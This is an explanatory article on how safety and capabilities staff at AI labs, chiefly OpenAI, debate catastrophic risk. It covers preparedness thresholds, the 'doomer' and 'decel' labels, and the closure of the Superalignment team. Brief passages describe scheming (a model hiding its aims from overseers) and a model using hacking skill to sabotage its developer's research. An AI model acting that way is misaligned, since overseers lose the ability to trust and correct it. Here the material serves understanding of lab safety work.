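# How safety teams and capabilities teams inside AI labs talk about catastrophic risk

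## What are safety teams and capabilities teams, and how can outsiders know what they say?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs some people to make its models more capable, others to sell them, and others to keep them from doing harm. Members of these groups have disagreed for years about catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control, up to human extinction. They disagree about how likely such harm is and how much speed or revenue a company should give up to make it less likely.

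Capabilities staff mainly work to make models more capable. They gather training data, design the model, train it on large clusters of chips, and check whether each version does better than the last at coding, mathematics or long tasks. Product staff turn the model into products and sell them. OpenAI called this division Applied. Safety staff find, measure or reduce the harm models could do.

### What each group does on a release

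Suppose a lab wants to release a new model in the autumn. Capabilities staff start training it in the spring, and by summer product staff are setting its price, building features around it and promising it to large customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI, describes what safety staff do at several stages. During research, they keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can reach. Once employees start using the model for their own work, safety staff test its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers or users intend) and monitor its behaviour. For the public release, they add defences against misuse.

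The most important step for catastrophic risk is checking a model against thresholds, which are levels of ability that the lab decided in advance to treat as dangerous. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains OpenAI's two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leaders then decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

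This machinery sometimes bites. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and safeguards cost something. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Capabilities and product staff have other uses for that computing power, so a dispute over risk is quite often a dispute over resources too. (OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself, so its thresholds may change.)

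Other labs have similar written rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found shared commitments on when to run tests, when to halt development and who should oversee the process. Outsiders have more trouble establishing who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades nine AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' consent.

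The groups' daily work also overlaps more than their names suggest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and also to follow instructions, which is a large part of why it is worth buying. The Future of Life Institute counts the technique as safety work in its questionnaire to companies, but an engineer who works on it could fairly claim to belong to either group.

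Outsiders have only rough guesses of how many safety staff the labs employ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimated that OpenAI had 15 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. Its author called these figures an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Commenters thought the figures were low; one put DeepMind's team above 40, and another suspected that the true total for the whole field was 1.5 times the post's estimate, or even double. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. When the Future of Life Institute asked the companies directly, OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers.

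Even if these groups were twice as large as the forum post estimates, they would still be small within companies that have thousands of employees. Two or three departures can change what outsiders hear from such a group, and outsiders can take the views of a few talkative members as those of the whole group.

### Which safety work concerns catastrophe

These companies use the word "safety" very broadly. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page carried a post about new protections for teenagers near one about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The people behind those two posts may have little to discuss with each other about human extinction.

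Alignment research is the part of safety work most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. Researchers try to make a system pursue what people intend even in situations that nobody tested, and much of their work is meant for models stronger than today's. Some practise interpretability, which means trying to read a model's internal computations. Others build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour safely. Alignment researchers do this work because they worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control.

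Testing for dangerous capabilities is meant to show what a model could do if it, or its user, wanted to cause harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. In biology, for instance, testers check whether the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI calls this work preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job of leading it includes working with research, policy and product teams to figure out how an attack might unfold, run the tests and set the thresholds.

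Product safeguards mostly deal with harm that is already happening. Staff filter out bad requests, block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and ban abusive accounts. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI says its platform safety teams do this work, and separates "frontier" risks from "non-frontier" ones. The categories overlap somewhat, since a filter against bioweapon recipes is both a product safeguard and a defence against catastrophe. A policy department may likewise handle both kinds of risk, writing a rule about election advertising and negotiating with a government over when a lab must stop training.

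"Safety staff" means different people at different companies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff, and described the center's mission only in terms of immediate product safety. OpenAI listed work on interpretability, on oversight and control, and against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

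"Catastrophic" has almost as wide a range of meanings. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with a Californian law on catastrophic risk, and the severe harms it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Extinction would kill over a hundred million times as many people. An engineer can take the risk of 50 deaths very seriously and think talk of extinction is fantasy, and a colleague who hears that engineer discuss "catastrophic risk" may not realize that the engineer isn't talking about extinction.

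### Where safety staff sit

A lab can organise safety work in three ways. It can create a separate safety team with its own head, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team, which it disbanded in 2024. It can place safety specialists inside the teams that train or ship models, where they answer to those teams' managers. Or it can have no safety team and make safety part of everyone's job.

Real companies mix these arrangements. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work over several teams and brought all governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In July 2026 OpenAI kept its safety teams but put them under a research leader. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wanted safety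 work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes a decent argument for Chen's position, which is that a central team can become the place where warnings get filed, because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Specialists who sit beside the engineers can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. But if each specialist covers one subject, there may be nobody who considers how the risks combine. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that strong hacking ability combined with long-range autonomy could allow a model to sabotage the company's own research. That danger falls between the hacking expert's job and the autonomy expert's. Dividing responsibility also makes it hard for a regulator, or for other staff, to tell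 afterwards who made a decision.

This choice rests on a distinction between insulation, which protects a team's judgments from commercial or managerial pressure, and isolation, which keeps those judgments from reaching the people who decide. Suppose four testers discover, nine days before a launch, that the new model can coach a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The head of product asks them for softer wording, and they refuse. They are insulated because a board committee sets their pay. But they are also isolated. Their report goes into a shared folder, nobody at the launch meeting opens it, and the model ships on time.

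If the chief executive instead reads the report, disagrees with it and launches anyway, the testers have been overruled but are not isolated. OpenAI's written rules allow this, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. People who resign in protest do not always say whether they are complaining that nobody heard the safety team or that nobody had to obey it.

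### How outsiders learn what staff think

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from quarrels, lawsuits and departures, and each kind is biased in a different direction. Hardly any comes from people who set out to record what lab staff believe.

Leaked memos are useful because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. The Next Web could describe the July 2026 reorganisation because Wired had reported on Chen's memo to staff. But managers write memos to persuade, and leakers choose which ones to release. A memo is good evidence of what a manager told employees, but not of whether they agreed. Court testimony is more reliable in one respect, because witnesses speak under oath and opposing lawyers can test what they say. But witnesses speak long after the events, answer only what the lawyers ask, and often have a stake in who wins.

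People who leave a lab speak more freely than people who stay. Their resignation statements are vivid, but they are a skewed sample because contented employees don't write them. Some leavers also join a rival lab and have a new employer to please. Current employees who post under their own names know that their managers can read their posts, so criticizing the lab is riskier for them than praising it. One critical post from a current employee therefore probably deserves more weight than several loyal ones.

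Anonymous sources escape that pressure, but readers cannot tell which team they belong to, or whether they were in the room or only heard about what happened. The names on an open letter help readers identify the speakers, but the text is usually a compromise among the signatories. A missing signature could mean that someone disagreed, was cautious or was away.

Press reports based on such material can mislead even when their facts are accurate. In August 2026 The Next Web, following the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied, and The Next Web added to its article that it should have asked the company before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides accepted that senior people now led biology and cybersecurity separately, but they disagreed about whether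 the team still existed under that arrangement.

An anonymous survey of every employee would avoid most of these problems if the quieter employees also answered. But the people most worried about AI are likely to be the most eager to respond. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies, not individuals, so the answers it received are official positions.

Nearly all these sources have financial or contractual reasons to be careful about what they say. Many employees hold shares, and OpenAI is heading for a stock market listing, so an alarming remark could cost the speaker a lot of money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not reports made inside the company or to regulators. It said it uses non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, only in specific cases where the agreement is mutual.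 The institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Outsiders know least about the views of product staff, who seldom discuss catastrophic risk in public. Their work does not require it, and telling customers that a product might help cause a catastrophe is a poor way to sell it. Much of what outsiders hear about their opinions therefore comes from executives, or from safety staff who have recently lost an argument with them. Product staff's silence is equally consistent with thinking the danger negligible, worrying about it privately, or never having thought much about it.

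OpenAI is far better documented than any other lab. More of its internal disputes have become public, and reporters follow its reorganisations closely. Claims about how "the labs" talk are therefore very often based on OpenAI, and they may not apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those two might have fewer leaks because their staff agree with each other more, because their staff are more loyal, or because fewer journalists are calling them.

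## Where did the labels "doomer" and "decel" come from, and who uses them inside the labs?

In late 2019, about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a vision for the company in a memo. At about the same time, he sorted the staff into exploratory research, safety and startup factions. Outsiders know of this through the journalist Karen Hao. Her reporting has called the groups both "tribes" and "clans", while her book uses only "clan", so it is unclear whether either word is the memo's exact wording.

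According to a summary of *Empire of AI*, Hao's book on OpenAI, the exploratory researchers wanted to push capabilities further, the safety researchers worried about misalignment and wanted to go slowly, and the startup people wanted products and momentum. Altman maintained that OpenAI needed all three. In the memo, safety came under "preparation", one of the areas in which OpenAI had to be number one, along with technical results, computing power and money.

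The exploratory research and startup clans correspond roughly to capabilities staff and product staff. Knowing that someone belongs to the safety clan tells you what they work on and probably which colleagues they spend time with, but not how likely they think extinction is. The later labels, "doomer" and "decel", supposedly indicate that too.

### Applied, Research and the people who left

The clans became formal divisions while OpenAI was building GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. The company set up its Applied division under Mira Murati to sell access to the model through an API, which lets other firms' software send it requests. Everyone else became part of Research, more or less by default.

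Then the staff fought over whether to open the API at all. Applied's leaders argued that controlled access for outsiders was the safest way to learn how the model behaved, and also the quickest way to earn money. Safety researchers replied that contact with the world before enough testing was exactly the danger. GPT-3 had turned out to write computer code surprisingly well. This thrilled the product people and alarmed the safety people, who thought such systems might one day speed up their own development. Nobody won the argument. A rumour that Google was about to release something similar ended it, and OpenAI went ahead. (Google in fact turned out to be the more cautious of the two.)

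By then, people in the safety camp thought Altman was manipulative and believed that the consultations came after the real decisions. Even without the word "doomer", people in Applied thought the safety objections were performative, maximalist or out of touch with reality.

Dario Amodei, the most prominent figure in the safety camp, left in December 2020. Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Paul Christiano and several GPT-3 authors, including Tom Brown, also left, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum thread from the time. Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former colleagues announced Anthropic the following year.

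Hao calls this break "The Divorce" in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book. As she tells it, the founders of Anthropic took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. They thought his lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft, which might be ordinary sharp practice in another executive, could put everybody at risk because he might end up controlling the most dangerous technology ever built. The summary of *Empire of AI* adds a less flattering motive, which is that Amodei and his allies wanted to steer frontier AI themselves. This is somewhat supported by their founding a company to train larger models, which people who left purely out of fear of large models would not obviously have done.

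Their departure weakened resistance to commercial plans inside OpenAI, but some safety advocates stayed. Others joined from a fast-growing movement outside the company, and by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI again had two sides that could clash.

Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that both factions took ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users as proof that they had been right. The commercial faction saw a hit and wanted more products. The other faction, which Hao called "the fear camp", saw people using the tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and wanted to slow down.

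Hiring also changed the balance. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI took on hundreds of people after ChatGPT's launch, often with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, while earlier staff had tended to come from AI research or safety. Much of what looked like polarisation may have come from these new hires rather than from anyone changing their mind.

### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned within five days. Three directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. Sutskever was also the company's chief scientist.

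The day after Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced it to two groups that had different principles but needed each other. The Economist headed its report *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023). According to a New York Times account reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, the board had contained "competing AI philosophies" from the beginning, with some people worried about the dangers and others focused on the benefits. Prospect, a British magazine, placed the "doomers" on the board and the accelerationists in opposition to them.

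The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* reported a dispute among the staff that partly supported the story of doomers against boomers. But the reporters who told that story did not know why the board had ousted Altman. Hao had interviewed ten current and former employees for an article that week, and when Hendrix asked her on 22 November why the board had done it, she said, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea."

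Later disclosures only partly fit the slogan. Two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues" (published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). That autumn, Sutskever had also sent other directors long memos in which he mainly accused Altman of dishonesty, including about safety procedures. A director could believe that accusation even if they thought the risk of extinction was tiny, but someone who thought the risk was very high would have more reason to care about the dishonesty, which is probably how the two complaints became one story.

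The employees' revolt also doesn't show how many staff sided with the boomers over the doomers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalled that the vast majority threatened to quit unless Altman returned, but staff had other reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and many feared that their shares would become worthless or that the technical work would fall apart. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, changed sides within the week, probably not because he had come to think the risk was much lower.

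### Where the words come from

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil depletion used "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse. The word later entered the argument about AI because of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good.

Their main tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people then counts the same as the certain death of 80 million, so even an unlikely extinction can become the top priority. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that funding for AI safety research with ties to the movement passed $100 million in 2021 and again in 2022, more than double the yearly average before that. The people who came with the money brought terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that artificial general intelligence,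 or AGI, leads to mass death or extinction.

Anyone can have a p(doom), whether 0.1% or 90%, but the word "doomer" isn't tied to any such scale. Some people in the safety community have tried to define one by reserving "doomer" for those who think alignment is close to hopeless, and calling the moderately anxious "worriers" and the unconcerned "dismissers". Few outsiders make these distinctions. NPR (2025) used "AI Doomers" for people who want to slow AI down. Prospect used it for thinkers who believe that AI could lead to the destruction of humanity, a broad definition that requires only thinking the outcome possible. In February 2023 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, texted Altman that the fate of civilisation was at stake. Altman replied "i agree with that", in an exchange that Internal Tech Emails took from the court record of Musk's lawsuit. Prospect's definition may well cover Altman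 as well as the doomers on the board that fired him.

"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, which its supporters write as "e/acc" and pronounce "ee-ack". The movement began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruism. It took shape on social media in 2022, where its best-known voice was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". It soon became a creed whose adherents hold that technological progress is good and that people have a moral duty to make it as fast as possible. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who would slow it down. The word is an insult because adherents see anyone who wants to go slower as shirking that duty.

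"Boomer" is mostly a pun. It rhymes with "doomer", suggests an economic boom, and recalls the dismissive slang for the postwar generation. *Gods and Demons* uses "doomers" for effective altruists and the wider safety community, and "boomers" for e/acc and its sympathisers.

"Effective altruist" also became an accusation. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Many people in the technology industry quickly dropped the label. A year after the collapse, Chris Lehane, a communications strategist who helped Altman return, blamed Altman's dismissal on a coup by rogue effective altruists.

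### Who uses them inside a lab

The best evidence would be a named employee calling a colleague a doomer or a decel in a message, in a post or under oath. Hao's chapter on the two camps has no example. Named insiders sometimes come close. Altman, for example, has told interviewers that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety. He was rejecting a body of work on grounds of temperament, but he didn't label the people who do it.

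Reporters give somewhat more detail about how people talk inside the labs, but it's often unclear who was speaking. Hao writes that the two groups "became colloquially known as the Doomers and Boomers". She doesn't say who called them that, and the passage is about Silicon Valley as a whole, so it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used either word. A former OpenAI employee has described Sutskever in 2023 as getting "super safety-pilled", a phrase that treats a change of opinion as something like a conversion. Some of the people journalists interviewed about Altman dismissed Sutskever and Amodei as hysterical doomers, but they interviewed investors, rivals and house guests as well as staff, and readers can't tell which of them said it.

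The many other uses of these labels come from outsiders. Journalists put "doomers" in headlines, as in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, and people who write guides to the AI debate use the word as a category. These pieces are good evidence of how people talk in the public debate, but poor evidence of how a safety researcher and a product manager talk to each other at OpenAI, and almost no evidence of how they talk at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

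There is even less documented use of "decel" inside the labs. Hao's chapter never uses the word, even in its account of e/acc. That may reflect where reporters look more than what employees say. People use "decel" mainly in social media posts and jokes, which plenty of lab employees read and write, so it would be surprising if none of them had ever said it at work. But the claim that capabilities staff routinely call their safety colleagues decels needs a source, and people who make it seldom give one.

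Safety staff have no equally catchy word for the other side. The most common is "accelerationist", which many of the people it is applied to would accept. Writers on the forums where safety researchers talk to each other also use "dismissers" and "boosters". Inside OpenAI, the harsher language was about Altman. According to *Gods and Demons*, many doomers felt that others were taking their safety research and twisting it for commercial ends, and they came to regard him as a pathological liar, a manipulative abuser and a threat to humanity in his own right. These accusations differ in kind from "decel" because they concern one man's conduct, which an investigator could in principle check.

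### What a label does in an argument

Suppose two employees disagree about whether to delay a launch for six more weeks of testing. They agree that the testing would cost $40 million and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. One puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 without the extra testing, so she expects the delay to avoid $25 million in damage and wants to ship. The other puts it at 1 in 500, so he expects the delay to avoid $50 million and wants to wait.

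The two employees' estimates differ by a factor of two. Neither can measure the risk well, but a colleague with some relevant test results might bring them together in an afternoon. Then somebody calls the second employee a doomer, and the discussion shifts to what sort of person worries about disasters. He could have defended his estimate of 1 in 500 by showing his working, but that doesn't answer a charge of gloominess, and bringing more evidence of danger only makes him look gloomier.

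Calling someone a "decel" turns the same estimate into a question of loyalty, because he wants to slow down the work that the company exists to do and that his colleagues are spending their weekends on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in 2024, has described experiencing something like this. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, interviewers asked him before his dismissal about his views on safety, his actions during the board crisis and the team's "loyalty" to the company. The firing is disputed, this is only one side of it, and nobody in the account says "decel". But if his account is right, the company was treating opinions about risk as evidence of his loyalty.

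Safety staff can also dismiss an argument by attacking the motive behind it. Applied's leaders argued that opening the GPT-3 API would let real users reveal problems that testers had missed. Replying "you just want the revenue" doesn't show that the argument was wrong, though it may have been.

These labels are all hard to apply to Amodei. He thought the danger was grave, but he also pushed OpenAI to build what was then the largest language model. As the summary of *Empire of AI* reconstructs his reasoning, bigger language models looked like the fastest route to AGI, and somebody was going to take it. If OpenAI got there first, it would have lead time to spend on safety, so it should build GPT-3 quickly. It did so on a Microsoft supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips. Hao rejects the premise that somebody was bound to take that route. She thinks OpenAI's path depended on particular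 founders, particular funding and Microsoft's machines, and that the race might have gone differently without them.

The label "doomer" would have badly misled a listener about Amodei. It suggests a high estimate of the risk, a wish to slow down and a job in safety, and only the first fully applied to him. *Gods and Demons* describes his position as accelerating the development of AI while throttling its adoption, which combines half of what a decel wants with half of what an accelerationist wants. His work at OpenAI covered both safety and GPT-3. The label fits Musk no better. The Star-Advertiser account lists him among those who worried about AI's dangers, and he went on to found his own AI company, xAI.

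Less famous people are in the same position. An engineer on a training team might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and stay because she thinks someone more careless would take her place. A safety colleague may see this as an excuse to keep a well-paid job, and a capabilities colleague may wonder why she works there at all. Both are guessing at her sincerity, but her belief and her job are consistent if her presence lowers the risk. That claim is convenient for her and may be false, but the label gives nobody a reason to check it.

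One could reasonably argue that all this makes too much of some slang. People who work together need short names for positions they argue about every week, and some of these differences are large. Applied and the safety researchers wanted opposite things from GPT-3. A group did leave together, and it would be hard for an outsider to explain why without mentioning a safety camp. Altman spoke of factions while insisting that OpenAI needed all of them, so the names don't have to be insults. Some people cheerfully apply them to themselves, and e/acc began as a joke.

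This is a good defence of words like "Applied" and "the safety clan", and of "accelerationist" for people who call themselves that. It works less well for "doomer" and "decel", because shorthand should save time without misleading people, and these two mislead in cases as central as Amodei and Musk. They also suggest that there are only two sides. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three: doomers, boosters, and "realists" who think AI is harmful but extinction is a distraction. Any two can side against the third. For example, doomers and boosters both expect AGI soon and think the realists are refusing to see it. Hao, who is critical of both camps, also sees this agreement and says they preach "from the same bible".

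Journalists have been moving away from the two-sided picture too. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presents a range of competing voices, whereas the press in November 2023 mostly saw two. The two-sided picture also leaves out some people inside the labs. An employee who builds billing software, thinks the chatbot is useful and has never formed a view on extinction is neither a doomer nor a boomer, and a company that has hired hundreds of people to sell its products may have many such employees.

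## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team end, and what did its leaders say?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control machines much smarter than people. The company closed the team after ten months. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and its researchers had lost arguments with executives over computing power throughout the winter.

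### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to run the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. OpenAI's existing methods, such as training on human ratings, work only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they can't do for a chip design that no engineer understands.

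Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would train models on tasks too hard for people to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and admitted they might fail. In a footnote, they added that success would include convincing other researchers that they had solved the problem.

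The work needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike seemed pleased. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he posted that 20% was "not a small amount", and most of his old alignment team joined the new one.

One member jokingly called the group the "notkilleveryoneism" team, and Shapira used the nickname that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The name was fairly accurate, since OpenAI already had people working on misuse, bias and disinformation in ChatGPT and described the new team's work as an addition to theirs.

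### Ten months

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for the humans who would someday have to supervise a superhuman system. But a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that a lack of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

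OpenAI's leaders set each team's computing budget every quarter. A researcher who needed more before the next quarterly budget could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for a new project. Kahn's sources said executives routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Kahn's questions.

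Most of the sources said the trouble grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never came back to work. Some press reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied it and said he no longer had access to its research. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win an argument about chips. One source, however, said the shortages had begun at the start. If that person is right, Sutskever's absence explains less, because the team was already short of chips while he was there.

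People began to leave. Fortune (2024) listed William Saunders, who resigned early in the year; Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April. Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned", and explained why in a thread that Friday.

On the same Friday, OpenAI confirmed that Superalignment no longer existed as a separate team. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). About 25 people remained, by Kahn's count, and managers told them they would move to other teams.

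OpenAI may have started closing the team before the team's leaders resigned, which makes it harder to blame the closure on their resignations. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already taking the team apart while Leike still ran it, and his resignation may have been partly a response. However, the company may have offered that timing to make the closure look planned.

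Campbell, a former employee, testified in the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that managers told her at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would be disbanded, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's statements from May 2024, which indicate a much earlier date, are better evidence. Campbell may have misremembered, or part of the team may have kept the name, since John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role after he left.

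### What Leike said

Leike made several complaints in his thread, and they differ in how far an outsider can check them.

Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. The leaders did not deny this, but what they disagreed about is harder to establish. His closest explanation was a list of subjects that he thought deserved far more of the company's "bandwidth", which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reproduced. The list includes security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact as well as superalignment, so he was asking for more than extra chips for his own researchers. He wanted this work done for the next generations of models.

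Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check, because OpenAI's allocation records would show whether he was right. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Outsiders don't have those records, but five of Kahn's sources supported his account. Leike's wording was mild, and he didn't mention the 20% pledge. The accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise came from anonymous sources.

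Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" made headlines. An investigator could in principle check part of this by finding out how many days testers had before each launch, which tests they skipped, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. Leike didn't name any launches or skipped tests. The claim about culture is harder to check, because two honest employees can attend the same meetings and disagree about whether their bosses care about safety.

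He also said that this had been going on "over the past years", which include July 2023, when he was publicly praising the company's promise of chips. The thread doesn't show whether he already thought then that safety was losing ground and hoped the new team would reverse it, or whether the refusals that winter changed how he saw the earlier years.

Leike called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor," but he gave no probability of catastrophe and did not ask OpenAI to stop building AGI. He wanted the company to put safety first. He also praised the people he had worked with outside his team. At the end he addressed all of OpenAI's employees, urging them to "feel the AGI" and, borrowing a favorite word of product staff, telling them that they could "ship" the change in culture. He criticized the company's leadership and did not accuse any engineers, though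 reporters have often treated the thread as evidence of a split between safety staff and capabilities staff.

Sutskever, the team's other founder, had given a much warmer farewell three days earlier, with nearly the opposite message about whether outsiders should worry. He said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and Fortune noted that he endorsed Altman, Murati and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, by name. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

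There are reasons to discount both men's statements. Sutskever had been away from the team for six months, so his confidence was not based on watching it try to get chips. He also had a large financial stake in the company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion and that OpenAI's mission was larger than its structure. Leike had just lost a long argument, and people in that position rarely give the other side's best case, but he had seen the refusals himself.

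### Twenty per cent of what?

Readers have interpreted the pledge in several ways, which differ greatly in how much computing power they would require. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had enough chips in July 2023 to do 100 units of work a year, and that its capacity then tripled every year. Here is how much the pledge would have required under four readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due by May 2024 | Units due over four years |
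|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has, every year | 17 | 800 |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 17 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 4 | 20 |
| 1% of the July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 |

Many people assumed the most generous reading, but it fits least well with the words "secured to date", which tie the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023. On the next reading, the team's share of the company's total would have fallen from 20% in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth, because the total grew. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it was due 20% a year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and much more later.

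In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that is a share of chips, the share of computing was probably smaller, since old chips do less work. The reported figure is far below what either version of 20% a year would require, and less than half of 5% a year. It is compatible only with the last row of the table.

I know of no evidence that OpenAI was holding back a large block of chips for the final year. Unless it was, it can't defend itself by arguing that it was on schedule when it closed the team and has until July 2027 to provide the rest of the promised computing power.

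The refusals are more informative than the percentages. The team was well below any ceiling on its compute and had a public four-year deadline, yet its requests for more were turned down. That suggests executives did not treat the pledge as a claim on the budget. The main reason to doubt this is that chips were scarce across the industry, and Kahn had no figures for how often other teams' requests were refused. If McGrew was refusing nearly everybody, Superalignment suffered from a general shortage, though the pledge of reserved compute should have protected it from one.

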